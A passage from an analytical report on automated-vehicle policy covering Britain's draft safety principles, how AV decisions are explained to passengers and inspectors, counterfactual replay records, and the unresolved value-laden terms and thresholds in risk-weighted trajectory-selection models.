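The best length is harder to settle. A short code is easier for the public to read, and a minister can keep it in force while the technology changes. The German government defended its abstract law on similar grounds. Developers, however, need to know whether they may release a software update that helps passengers but slightly endangers cyclists. They can find the answer in the European text but not in the British draft.

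A government can publish both short principles with legal force and a longer commentary that applies them to cases. It could also borrow from ISO and require each company to give the regulator its own written driving rules, so that the regulator can see how the company settled the points left open. The British consultation document already contains part of such a commentary, including the sentence that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. But the transport secretary will have no duty to consult that sentence unless the government moves it into the statement it lays before Parliament.

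## Explaining vehicle decisions to users

A policy written for ministers or developers may also have to satisfy a passenger who wants to know why her car is behaving oddly. Suppose she is late for a meeting and her AV has been driving slowly behind a cyclist for several minutes, although the opposite lane is empty. The operator could cite a published rule, go through the reasons for and against overtaking, or report what happened in the software. Any of these might satisfy her, but only the rule comes from the policy.

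### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put this situation to 18 experts in a Delft University of Technology study, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. In their version, the passenger will reach the office on time in 20 minutes if the AV keeps its speed. The AV then comes up behind a cyclist riding half as fast, on a road with solid double yellow lines that vehicles must not cross. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for now.

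If the AV slows from 40 km/h to follow the cyclist at 20, each kilometre takes three minutes instead of one and a half. The AV therefore has to weigh 90 seconds of the passenger's time per kilometre against a traffic rule and a small risk of a collision. Rules about unavoidable accidents don't help with this decision. The table gives three explanations the passenger might hear if the AV stays behind the cyclist.

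| Explanation | In the cyclist's case | What someone needs in order to give it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that the manoeuvre served | Self-driving vehicles obey road markings | The published policy |
| The reasons weighed in this case | Overtaking would have saved a minute or two, but only by crossing the lines with a limited view ahead | Knowledge of the scene and of what the designers wanted the vehicle to consider |
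| The cause inside the software | The planner discarded every trajectory that crossed a solid line | The vehicle's records |

A short policy best explains a vehicle's decision when it rules out the alternative. The first of the British draft principles is that self-driving vehicles should comply with traffic laws and road markings. A passenger whose vehicle waits to comply with them can read this principle in seconds and predict that the next self-driving vehicle on the road will also wait.

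The policy explains less where the law has exceptions. One of the experts said that in the UK a driver may overtake a cyclist who is doing less than 10 mph (16 km/h). An AV behind such a cyclist could legally wait or overtake, so the principle of obeying the law would not explain its choice. The company might cite the principle on interacting safely with vulnerable road users, but that would not explain the choice either, because it supports both waiting patiently and overtaking with a wide gap.

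At that point the passenger needs the reasons for this particular decision, such as the length of clear road ahead, the cyclist's speed, her own delay and the queue building up behind. She learns more from a comparison, for instance that the AV would have overtaken if it had been able to see another 100 metres of road. A list of factors alone is not enough, because the same factors would be on it if the AV had overtaken.

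The cause inside the software may be different. The planner may have discarded every trajectory that crossed a solid line before it scored the rest. It may have scored an overtaking trajectory and rejected it because it gives heavy weight to head-on collisions. The software may have misclassified a reflection as an oncoming car. Or a neural network trained on human driving may have learned to stay behind cyclists, with no line of code that corresponds to the traffic rule. In each case, the operator could truthfully tell the passenger that waiting complied with the law, but the law was the reason for waiting only if the planner ruled out overtaking because of the lines.

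### Eighteen experts and thirteen kinds of reason

Suryana and colleagues asked which reasons an AV should respond to. They started from meaningful human control, an idea that came out of debates about autonomous weapons. In Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's theory, published in 2018, people keep control of an automated system only if it meets a "tracking" condition, meaning that its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. This doesn't require anyone to have a hand on the wheel, but the AV should stop waiting behind the cyclist if the reasons for waiting disappear.

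The interviews began with open questions about what an AV should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. From the answers, Suryana and colleagues drew thirteen categories of reasons:

- Six concern law and society: regulatory compliance, social legitimacy, fairness, the environment, local norms, and acceptance by users and the public.
- Four concern the drive itself: safety, efficiency, comfort, and interaction with other people.
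- Three concern the running of the system: continuous control of the vehicle, handing control back to a driver, and the driver's alertness.

They also recorded whose reasons these were. Lawmakers care about compliance, for example, while comfort is mainly the passenger's concern.

The experts then watched a video of the cyclist's case. Those who expected the AV to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, and five of them thought a human driver would take over to do it, which is not possible in a robotaxi. Several experts said the AV *should* overtake, even if it had to cross the lines. They argued that waiting disrupts traffic, frustrates passengers and makes the cyclist uncomfortable by keeping a car close behind him. Only one, the specialist in AV law, said it should stay behind the cyclist.

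Suryana and colleagues used these answers to build a framework with three guidelines. Safety always comes first. Where strict obedience to the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the AV should act pragmatically, as long as safety is fully maintained. Otherwise it should obey the law by default, and any departure must be justified and limited.

Others have been less permissive. Bonnefon and colleagues want policymakers to consider when an AV may break a traffic rule, but their reason is that the rules are a means to road safety, which doesn't justify breaking one to save time. Respondents to the Ethical Roads survey were firmly against breaking a rule merely to avoid holding up traffic. Driving in the opposite lane also always adds some risk, so an AV that literally applied the condition that safety be "fully maintained" would never cross the lines.

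The study's questions about the video asked what the road users *would* do, so the opinions on what the AV should do came only from experts who volunteered them. It would therefore be a mistake to report that 17 of the 18 experts favoured crossing. Later in the interview, the experts directly ranked three options (stay behind, squeeze past within the lane, or use the opposite lane), but the paper leaves those answers for future work. The paper also counts one expert as a supporter of overtaking while describing the same person as a strict rule-follower on principle.

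The sample is narrow too. Suryana and colleagues found the experts through their own networks and by referral, and 18 of the 35 they approached agreed to take part. Twelve were academics, six worked in industry, and none was a regulator or an insurer. The text mentions seven countries, but the table of participants lists only four: seven people from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the UK and one from Israel. The thirteen categories are probably more robust than the framework, because a small sample affects a list of relevant reasons less than it affects a ranking.

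Suryana and colleagues use "reasons" to mean considerations that justify an action, as distinct from the motives that lead someone to act. Their categories therefore make a good checklist of what an explanation might mention, but they cannot show which consideration, if any, made a particular vehicle wait.

### What the official texts ask for

In Recommendation 14, the European expert group of Bonnefon and colleagues said people should be able to get factual, intelligible explanations of how a vehicle's systems reached a decision and why it was justified, especially when the outcome has harmed them. Manufacturers should use vocabulary that people understand, be open about what the vehicle can do, and make outcomes traceable. The group's main argument is that people cannot contest a decision that nobody explains to them. If a car fails to recognise a pedestrian, for instance, she needs to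 know why before she can show that the system discriminates.

Recommendation 15 calls for public education, because even a well-designed explanation will be hard to follow for someone with little technical knowledge. Recommendation 18 gives the people and organisations behind the vehicle a duty to explain. They must be able to justify its operation before suitable bodies, and the system must not be too complex or opaque for them to do so. It is sensible to give them this duty, since an inquiry will need more answers than a dashboard message can provide.

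IEEE 7001, the 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), separates the audiences more carefully into users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. It defines levels of transparency for each audience, from 0 (none) to 5. For users, the lower levels consist of documentation and training material. At higher levels, users can ask the system why it just did something and, higher still, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Accident investigators instead need recorded data, as they do after a plane crash.

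IEEE 7001 defines separate transparency levels for different audiences, so a vehicle can do well for one and badly for another. An AV with a "why?" button may reach a high level for its passenger even if investigators get too little data to check the answers. A button inside the car also doesn't help bystanders, such as cyclists.

### Whether explanations help passengers

People expect explanations to help. In a survey of 30 people in *What's Happening* (2025), 21 said they felt uneasy when they could not understand an AV's behaviour, and 27 believed they would trust it more if it could explain its actions. Experiments give this some support. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car agent should speak, summarises earlier research in which explaining why a vehicle acts could improve understanding and trust more than describing the action alone. People's responses also depended on how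 risky the situation felt, when the explanation came and whether it was correct.

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) tested people's understanding directly. They first collected over 300 questions by letting 17 people question a supposed AV while a researcher secretly typed the answers. In the main experiment, 83 people each watched six videos of drives, some of which ended in a crash or near-crash. After each video, one group got no explanation, another read a written one, a third could question a chatbot, and the fourth got both the text and the chatbot. Everyone then took a quiz about what had happened.

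The median score was 56.74 with no explanation and 65.07 with a written explanation. With only the chatbot it was 58.33, which was not a statistically significant gain over no explanation, and with both it was again 65.07. The chatbot answered questions about the drive with about 95% accuracy, so errors were not the main problem. People who had only the chatbot asked mostly about other matters, such as how AVs work in general. Just 42% of their questions concerned the drive they had watched, and passengers are unlikely to ask about something they don't know they missed.

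The written text described the events covered in the quiz, so part of the gain may come from having read the answers. The result still supports a policy of giving passengers a short explanation without their having to ask.

A wrong explanation can do harm. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people in the United States simulated drives by an AV that always drove correctly. Each person saw nine drives, each in three versions that differed only in the explanation. In the accurate version of one drive, the car said it was braking for a pedestrian. In the second version, it gave a wrong reason, that a cyclist was crossing. In the third, it was also wrong about its own action and said it was merging right.

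| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the AV (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the AV rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower even though it had not changed. The reaction seems reasonable, because a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misread the scene and braked correctly by luck. The participants were young, with an average age under 24. No group watched the drives without explanations, so the experiment cannot show that an accurate explanation is better than none.

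The errors were also easy to spot, because anyone could see that the supposed cyclist was a pedestrian. The passenger in the Delft case can see the yellow lines but not the planner's scores. If the screen gives the lines as the reason for waiting when the real cause is a phantom car, the passenger will see nothing that contradicts the explanation. Kaufman and colleagues cite research on another kind of AI system in which non-experts tended to believe wrong explanations. A company that wants its passengers' trust therefore has a much stronger incentive to be right about what they can see than about the software.

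### A good reason that was not the cause

The experiment by Molaei and colleagues incidentally shows how much an explanation can differ from the cause of a decision. They told participants that the videos came from an AV, but the footage came from ordinary cars with human drivers. The chatbot was a language model given experts' notes on each video and the instruction "Pretend that you are an autonomous vehicle and you are driving". After one near-crash, it said it had got too close to the vehicle in front because of a lapse of attention, which was presumably the human driver's. The written explanations still improved people's understanding of the events.

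That is fine in an experiment about understanding, but a company could build a product the same way. One program would drive, and a language model would look at the scene and write a suitable reason. For the car behind the cyclist, the model would probably mention the double yellow lines. Because the lines and the rule both exist, the explanation would sound right even if the planner had stopped the car for a reflection. The company might not know that the explanation was false.

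An inaccurate explanation does little harm to a passenger on her way to the office. But the fault it hides stays in the software, and the next time the AV detects a car that isn't there, it may brake hard in front of a lorry. A regulator may also believe that the vehicle follows a rule that its planner does not contain, and discover the mistake only on a road where the planner's behaviour differs from what the rule requires.

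To find the real cause, an inspector can replay the recorded scene in the same software and change one thing at a time. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend this type of explanation, which they call counterfactual. A different change would reveal each of the four causes suggested earlier.

| If the AV waited because of | It should overtake in a replay where |
|---|---|
| A ban on crossing solid lines | The lines are broken instead of solid |
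| A heavy weight on head-on collisions | The weight is lower, or the view ahead is longer |
| A false detection of an oncoming car | The phantom car is gone |
| A learned habit of staying behind cyclists | The cyclist is a slow tractor |

The method, which Bonnefon and colleagues call "safe and easy", is safe because nobody has to repeat the manoeuvre on a road, but it is not always easy, because two causes can operate at once. If the planner bans crossing solid lines and has also detected a phantom car, removing only one of these causes does not change the decision, so the inspector has to try removing both together. With a neural network that works directly from camera images, somebody has to edit the images, and the network may react to traces of the editing.

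A replay is possible only if the company has kept the right records:

- what the software had detected, including anything that was not there;
- the candidate trajectories with their scores, and those that the planner discarded without scoring;
- the software version and settings, so that an unaltered replay reproduces what the car did;
- the explanation that the passenger received, and the program and data that produced it.

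The most important evidence for checking a car's stated reason for waiting behind a cyclist is the set of trajectories its planner evaluated. These show whether overtaking was among the options and, if so, why the planner rejected it. Video of the cyclist, the double yellow lines and the waiting car would fit the stated reason even if the planner had never evaluated overtaking. A planner that applies an ordered list of rules makes this check easier, since it can log the rule that eliminated each option.

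Inspectors can also do a cruder check without access to the planner, by comparing the explanation with the company's other trips. If its AVs cross the same solid lines to pass slow tractors, the lines cannot be the whole reason they wait behind cyclists.

### Britain's decision to leave explainability out

It is not yet clear who will require such records in Britain. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, from June 2025, proposed leaving explainability out of the principles. It called explainability a "core enabler" of regulating AI safety, but also a developing area of research. The department expected explainability to help the regulator of vehicles in use and the inspectors who will investigate incidents without assigning blame, and said that expectations for companies "may be set within the wider regulatory framework".

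There is a fair case for leaving explainability out of the principles. They are about how a vehicle drives, and a car could drive superbly without ever explaining its decisions. A one-line principle in favour of explainability might also do harm, because a company could satisfy it with a language model's commentary.

Those who disagreed wanted a principle on explainability, on cyber resilience or on both. According to the Department for Transport's summary of responses, supporters of an explainability principle argued that people need to understand why AVs behave as they do to trust them. They also feared that leaving it out would weaken ethical oversight and make fairness harder to secure. The trust argument is weaker, since a false explanation can also produce trust. The fairness argument is better because the remedy for unfair behaviour depends on its cause. If AVs pass too close to cyclists,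 the regulator has to know whether the vehicles detect cyclists late or give too little weight to the risk cyclists face.

Of the 61 people and organisations that answered the question, 61% agreed with the department and 26% disagreed. The question covered three excluded principles at once, so the figures do not show how many objected to omitting explainability. Some of those who agreed added that leaving the principles out must not reduce transparency.

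In its June 2026 consultation, the Department for Transport kept to its position. It referred readers to a document setting out its emerging approach to cyber security, but named no such document for explainability. This is the main weakness of its position, because leaving a subject to another part of the framework is justified only if that part deals with it.

Respondents to the call for evidence suggested monitoring AVs with sensor data, video and the vehicles' own event recorders. These would show what a car did and much of what it detected, but not necessarily which trajectories it rejected. The government can require companies to share data when it authorises their vehicles, so it could ask for the planner's records at that stage without changing the ten principles. It could also allow a company to give a reason for a manoeuvre only if the company's records show that the reason affected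 the choice. A company that could not trace the cause could then tell the passenger behind the cyclist that waiting complied with the law, but not that the car waited because of the law.

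## Finding what the policy leaves undecided

A company's records can show that its planner scored and rejected a trajectory, but nobody can judge the score without knowing what the policy required. The sixth principle of the British draft says that a vehicle should try to minimise the risk to people inside and outside it, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Before a programmer can implement this, she has to know how to measure a risk, whether to add different people's risks together, what to compare an "increase" with, and where "disproportionate" begins. Words like these are value-laden terms, because somebody has to make a moral choice before anyone can put a number on them.

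Poszler and colleagues looked for such terms systematically. They combined requirements from regulations, standards, guidelines and academic work into a five-step decision model for hazardous situations. Every step needs numbers, and the official texts supply hardly any, so working through the model shows fairly precisely what those texts leave undecided.

### The five steps

1. **Compute the risks.** The AV lists its possible trajectories. For each trajectory and each road user, it multiplies the collision probability by the estimated harm, r = c × h. It also records lesser goals such as comfort.
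2. **Classify the situation.** The AV checks a short list of duties, for instance that nobody's risk may exceed 0.2. If it cannot fulfil them, it switches to a hazard mode in which only risk counts and comfort and progress drop out.
3. **Exclude trajectories.** If a road user's collision probability is above 0.8, the harm to them must not exceed 0.7. If the harm is above 0.8, the probability must not exceed 0.6. The AV discards any trajectory that breaks either restriction.
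4. **Adjust for vulnerability.** The AV multiplies each risk by a weight v for the type of road user, giving vr = v × r. The weights are 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for motor vehicles.
5. **Select.** For each remaining trajectory, the AV calculates the aggregated risk U, which is the sum of everyone's adjusted risks, and the risk inequality E, which is the sum of the differences between every pair of road users:

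U = Σ vrᵢ

E = Σ |vrᵢ − vrⱼ|, counting each pair once

It then chooses the trajectory with the lowest value of w_E × E + w_U × U, where w_E sets the importance of equality and w_U sets the importance of the total.

The steps draw on different moral theories. The duties in step 2 are deontological, the total in step 5 is utilitarian, and the inequality term is egalitarian. Step 3 is a softened version of maximin, the principle of judging an option by how its worst-off person fares. A strict maximin rule would reject any trajectory that might kill someone, however unlikely the collision. Step 3 allows a trajectory that risks severe harm if the probability is low enough.

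Poszler and colleagues offer all these figures purely as illustrations. Real risks would have to be many thousands of times smaller.

### Four ways to crash

In their example, an AV can hit an oncoming car, the car in front, a pedestrian on the pavement, or a wall. The table gives the risks from step 1.

| Trajectory | AV | Oncoming car | Car in front | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the oncoming car | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
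| Hit the car in front | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Hit the wall | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

Each trajectory puts at least one road user above 0.2, so the AV enters hazard mode. (Poszler and colleagues write that every trajectory puts everyone above 0.2, which their table does not support, but one person is enough.) In step 3, the AV discards the trajectory towards the pedestrian, because her harm of 0.9 is above 0.8 and her collision probability of 0.8 is above 0.6. According to the article, this trajectory breaks both restrictions, but the other restriction applies only to probabilities above 0.8, and hers is exactly 0.8. A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but a programmer has to choose between "more than" and "at least".

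Step 4 halves the risks to the vehicles and leaves the pedestrian's unchanged. For the collision with the oncoming car, the adjusted risks are 0.125, 0.12, 0 and 0. They add up to 0.245, and the six differences between them add up to 0.005 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.495.

| Trajectory | Aggregated risk U | Inequality E | Score with weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the oncoming car | 0.245 | 0.495 | 0.37 |
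| Hit the car in front | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.475 |
| Hit the wall | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The AV therefore steers into the oncoming car. The published scores are 0.38, 0.49 and 0.58 because Poszler and colleagues rounded the adjusted risks first. They also swap the labels E and U in the text here, so the tables are more reliable for checking the example.

### Which of the numbers mattered

Most of the numbers in this example could change without affecting the outcome. The collision with the oncoming car has both the lowest total and the lowest inequality, so it ranks first however the designer weights the two. It also ranks first if everyone's vulnerability weight is 1. Step 3 makes no difference either, because the trajectory towards the pedestrian would have come last anyway, with a total of 0.81 and an inequality of 2.25.

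The outcome is much more sensitive to the thresholds. If the limit in step 2 were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the AV could hit either car without breaching a duty, so it would not be in hazard mode and comfort would count. In the article's table, hitting the car in front has a value of 0.9 for the AV's lesser goals and hitting the oncoming car has a value of 0.5, so the AV might well choose to hit the car in front. A stricter step 3 could have the same effect. If it ruled out any option that gave someone facing harm above 0.3 a collision probability above 0.55, only the collision with the car in front would remain.

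Some choices are hidden because the formulas have no symbol for them. The AV has presumably crossed into the oncoming driver's lane, but the model has no input for who was already in danger. A policy that forbade steering towards people outside the vehicle's path would probably rule out the winning trajectory. The example also treats each car as one road user, however many people are in it. If the oncoming car held four people and the AV counted them separately, the total for hitting it would rise from 0.245 to 0.605, the highest of the three. The German parliament left open whether software may count people in this way, and here it depends on what a programmer takes "traffic participant" to mean.

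### A case where the weights decide

Suppose an AV can pass a cyclist in two ways, with the adjusted risks after step 4 shown below. The figures are invented and far larger than the risks in real traffic.

| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Aggregated risk U | Inequality E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shared | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The concentrated path has the lower total, and the shared path is more equal. Let w be the weight on the total, and 1 − w the weight on inequality. The scores are:

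Concentrated: 0.30w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30

Shared: 0.35w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.01 + 0.34w

The two paths score equally when w = 0.29 / 0.34, or about 0.85. The AV takes the shared path when w is lower than that and the concentrated path when it is higher. With equal weights, it takes the shared path, which scores 0.18, well below the concentrated path's 0.30.

The wording of the British sentence allows either path. A company that programmed the concentrated path could argue that it minimised total risk, since 0.30 is less than 0.35. It could add that the shared path disproportionately increases the passenger's risk, raising it by 0.17 to lower the cyclist's by only 0.12. A company that programmed the shared path could reply that its competitor had left cyclists with all the risk. The sentence also doesn't specify a baseline for an "increase". If the baseline is a human driver who would have exposed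 the cyclist to a risk of 0.35, neither path increases her risk.

It also matters whether a regulator looks at one manoeuvre or a year's driving. Suppose AVs always take the path with the lowest total risk, which puts the whole 0.30 on the cyclist half the time and on the passenger the other half. Each then bears 0.15 on average, less than if the AVs always shared the risk, so minimising the total is better for both groups. But if the concentrated risk nearly always falls on the cyclist, because she has no metal shell, averaging over the year barely lowers her risk. The word "group" in the British sentence suggests the longer view, but a planner has to score each manoeuvre as it arises.

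Even after somebody has set the weights, the inequality formula can produce odd results. Suppose six people who are not at risk on either path come into view on the pavement. The concentrated path now has an inequality of 2.10 and the shared path 2.11, because the formula compares each bystander's zero risk with both the cyclist's risk and the passenger's. The concentrated path would then score better on both measures, and the AV would put the whole risk on the cyclist because of bystanders whom neither path endangers. A developer could avoid this by comparing only people who are at risk on at least one path, but would then have to decide how small a risk to ignore.

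Other developers have implemented "disproportionate" differently. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that penalizes large differences in risk, to discourage lowering the total by "disproportionately increasing the risk for specific individuals". It protects individuals rather than groups and has no vulnerability weights. Its developers could cite the British sentence as confidently as anyone using the five-step model.

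### The open terms and who might fill them

Poszler and colleagues list the terms that need figures and suggest where the figures could come from.

| Term | What somebody has to decide | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Which duties apply, and what level of risk breaches them | Engineering measures such as the time left before a collision |
| Maximum collision probability and harm | When a trajectory is unacceptable whatever its advantages | Today's human drivers, injury scales, limits on radiation exposure |
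| Types of road user | Which types exist, and in what order | Expert deliberation, within the ban on using personal characteristics |
| Vulnerability weights | How much more a pedestrian's risk counts than a motorist's | Public preferences, expert deliberation |
| Distribution principles | Whether equality, the total or something else should count | Medicine, where doctors also choose between equal treatment and the greatest benefit |
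| Weights on the principles | How much inequality a lower total can justify | Surveys in which people choose between distributions of risk |

I think the comparison with radiation is the most useful. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed limiting both the dose any individual receives and the collective dose, with priority for the individual limit. In the cyclist's case, an individual limit of 0.25 would exclude the concentrated path. A limit of 0.35 would allow both paths, and the vehicle would then take the one with the lower total risk. Setting the limit is still a moral choice, but "no one may bear more than this" is easier to debate in public than a weight of 0.85 on aggregated risk. Governments also have experience with such limits. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and rules on safe distances already set thresholds implicitly by weighing risk against the flow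 of traffic.

Surveys can help set the vulnerability weights only if the purpose of the weights is clear. A pedestrian's fragility already raises the estimated harm h, so a weight for fragility counts it twice. Poszler and colleagues intend this and call it double protection. Another possible reason for the weight is that people on foot or on bicycles bring less danger to the road. In Krügel and Uhl's lane-positioning survey, people left a cyclist marginally more room than a car with one occupant, although every crash was equally deadly. Fragility cannot explain that difference, and Krügel and Uhl suggest that the smaller danger cyclists pose might justify it. The effect was statistically weak, so it would not support a figure as precise as 0.8.

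The two reasons conflict for motorcyclists, who are fragile but ride fast, heavy machines. The five-step model would presumably group them with motor vehicles and give them a weight of 0.5, the same as somebody in a lorry. The British draft lists them with pedestrians and cyclists as people more at risk.

Giving everybody's concerns equal weight doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) considered an AV behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. The AV could pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each option's score combined a policymaker's interest in staying in lane, a driver's interest in saving time, and a cyclist's interest in safety and comfort. With equal weights, overtaking illegally with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind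 scored lowest. Other weights gave other options the highest score.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on further choices, such as how fast each score declines. In the policymaker's score, the penalty for leaving the lane follows an exponential curve with a constant of 0.2. If the distances are in metres, straying by one metre lowers the score by only 18%. A government that wanted to strictly forbid crossing the line would set the score to zero for any crossing. The cyclist's score also falls when a car follows her for a long time, which helps explain why even the closest pass did better than waiting.

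Companies have set such numbers without waiting for a policy. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses a 2015 Google patent in which an AV is stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic lights. The AV could move left for a better view, at a small risk of a crash. The patent's example assigns a penalty of 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle and 50 to interfering with a planned right turn. With a crash probability of 0.01%, the expected penalty for the crash is 2, so interfering with the turn counts 25 times as much as the risk of the crash. No legislature or expert commission chose that ratio, though it may be sensible.

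### Which risk, and whose estimate

Even the first step, r = c × h, involves a choice. Multiplying probability by harm gives the expected harm, which is only one way to summarise an uncertain outcome. Suppose one trajectory gives a pedestrian a 10% chance of a light injury, scored at 0.2, and another gives her a 1% chance of death, scored at 1. The expected harm is 0.02 for the first trajectory and 0.01 for the second.

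| Measure of risk | Light injury, 10% | Death, 1% | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.02 | 0.01 | The small chance of death |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 1.0 | The light injury |
| Average of the worst 10% of outcomes | 0.2 | 0.1 | The small chance of death |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | 0.2 | 1.0 | The light injury |

"Minimise risk" is compatible with every row. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, therefore gives each rule its own risk measure ρ and threshold γ. The planner scores a trajectory by how far its risk exceeds the threshold:

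max(ρ − γ, 0)

All trajectories below the threshold count as equally good, so the planner doesn't sacrifice everything else to make a tiny risk slightly smaller. In Wongpiromsarn's proposal, a regulator could write the rules for judging a drive afterwards, while the designer adds the risk measures for planning. This division is practical, but the designer still has to choose between the rows of the table.

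The probability c can also depend on what the AV does. Wongpiromsarn mentions that when an AV slows down near a crossing, a pedestrian may become more likely to step out, so the risk of slowing down depends on how the software predicts she will react.

Road users may also estimate the same risk differently. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe an AV that overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The AV has tracked the car throughout and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the people in the car have not seen it coming. In one of the simulations, an AV that took account of others' risk had to merge between other vehicles. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the simulated drivers were fairly certain about its next movement, but braked and merged into a wider gap further back when they were less certain. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the drivers' uncertainty by hand because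 models for estimating it are still at an early stage. A policy of minimising risk "to all" doesn't specify whether the AV's estimate is the only one that counts.

### Laws that use "safe" in two senses

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) examined UN, EU, German and British regulations in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* and found no definition of "safety" or "risk" in any of them. They had to infer the meanings from context, and distinguished an absolute notion of safety, under which no risk is acceptable, from a relative one, under which a sufficiently low risk is acceptable.

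The UN and EU rules consistently use a relative standard. Both require freedom from "unreasonable" risk, meaning a higher overall risk than with a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. A developer can apply this standard, but it remains unclear which kinds of harm to include in the comparison.

The German rules mix the two notions. Besides the permit condition that operation must not endanger anyone's life or health, Nolte and colleagues cite a provision on vehicles that have entered a "minimal risk" state, for example by stopping at the roadside after a fault. If a vehicle in this state causes a hazard to traffic, someone must remove it immediately. But a minimal risk is still a risk, so a strict reading would require removal after every such stop. The standard of comparison also varies. For approval of an operating area, AVs need only avoid adding significantly to the usual danger,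 while their test cases must be suitable for showing that they are safer than human-driven vehicles.

These contradictions affect step 2 of the decision model. Under the absolute notion, the limit on anyone's risk would be zero, every situation would be a hazard, and the AV could never consider its passengers' wish to arrive. Under the relative notion, the limit is above zero, but the German rules contain no figure for it. A cautious company cannot comply with both readings, so it has to ask the authority what the words mean or wait for a court to decide.

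Nolte and colleagues consider the British Act the most consistent of the texts because it openly treats safety as a matter of what is acceptable. They also find traces of three kinds of harm in it: injury, breaches of traffic rules and inconvenience to the public. But the Act's consistency does not give developers a number for acceptable risk, and counting more kinds of harm leaves more to weigh. If blocking a street is a harm, somebody has to decide how many minutes of blocked traffic equal a small risk to a cyclist.

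### What the camera counts as a person

The five steps begin with a list of road users, but the design of the software that compiles the list already involves a moral choice. A neural network assigns probabilities to the possible labels for an object, and a decision rule uses them to pick one. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti et al., 2022) gives the example of an image patch to which the network assigns a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog.

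The usual rule picks the more probable label, which here is street, at 0.6 against 0.4 for dog. Suppose that mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as mistaking street for a dog. The expected harm of the label "street" is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and that of "dog" is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the software should label the patch as a dog. In general, if missing an object is k times as bad as a false alarm, the software should report the object whenever the probability that it is there is above 1 / (1 + k). This threshold is one in three for k = 2 and one in a hundred for k = 99.

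The usual rule is the special case that gives all errors equal weight. An engineer who uses it without ever thinking about the weights therefore still treats overlooking a person as no worse than braking for an empty road. Hardly anyone would defend this as a principle. Chan and colleagues note that the German and European ethics recommendations don't explicitly mention the problem.

Chan and colleagues instead asked the public how serious various errors would be. In an online survey, 520 people gave 5,045 answers, rating errors from 1 to a million times as bad as confusing a car with a bus. About half of the answers came from people who imagined being passengers in the AV, and the rest from people who imagined being outside it. Chan and colleagues then used the average ratings in a network that labels street scenes, and counted the people it overlooked within the braking distance of a car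 travelling at 50 km/h.

| Source of the error costs | People overlooked | Share of "human" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, all errors equal | 745 | 88.2% |
| Respondents as passengers | 534 | 85.0% |
| Respondents outside the car | 607 | 86.2% |

With the passengers' costs, the same network missed 211 fewer people than with the usual rule, but it raised more false alarms. Too many false alarms would make a car brake repeatedly for no reason, endangering anyone behind it.

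The respondents outside the car judged mistaking a person for road to be about 320,000 times as bad as the reference error, compared with 55,000 times for the passengers. Surprisingly, the network overlooked more people when it used the outside respondents' weights. They had also given higher weights to the opposite errors, such as mistaking road for a person, and only the ratio between the weights affects the label. Requiring a high weight for overlooking a human would therefore not be enough, and a policy drafter would have to specify the ratio.

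The figures come from one network and one type of camera. Real AVs also use radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so a person one sensor misses may still appear on the list. Many respondents also found the questions hard, and Chan and colleagues do not recommend using the resulting costs in cars. Still, the experiment shows that a pedestrian's protection can fail before step 1. If the software labels her as road, the table of risks has no row for her, so a vulnerability weight of 1.0 is never applied.

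### The case for leaving terms open

Drafters often leave these terms open deliberately. Poszler and colleagues kept their model abstract so that the figures could come from law and public preferences and could change without a new model. A number needs evidence, and a commission that fixed the weight on aggregated risk at 0.85 today could not explain why it had not chosen 0.8. A bad number in a law may be harder to correct than a vague word. Suitable thresholds may also differ between a motorway and a school street.

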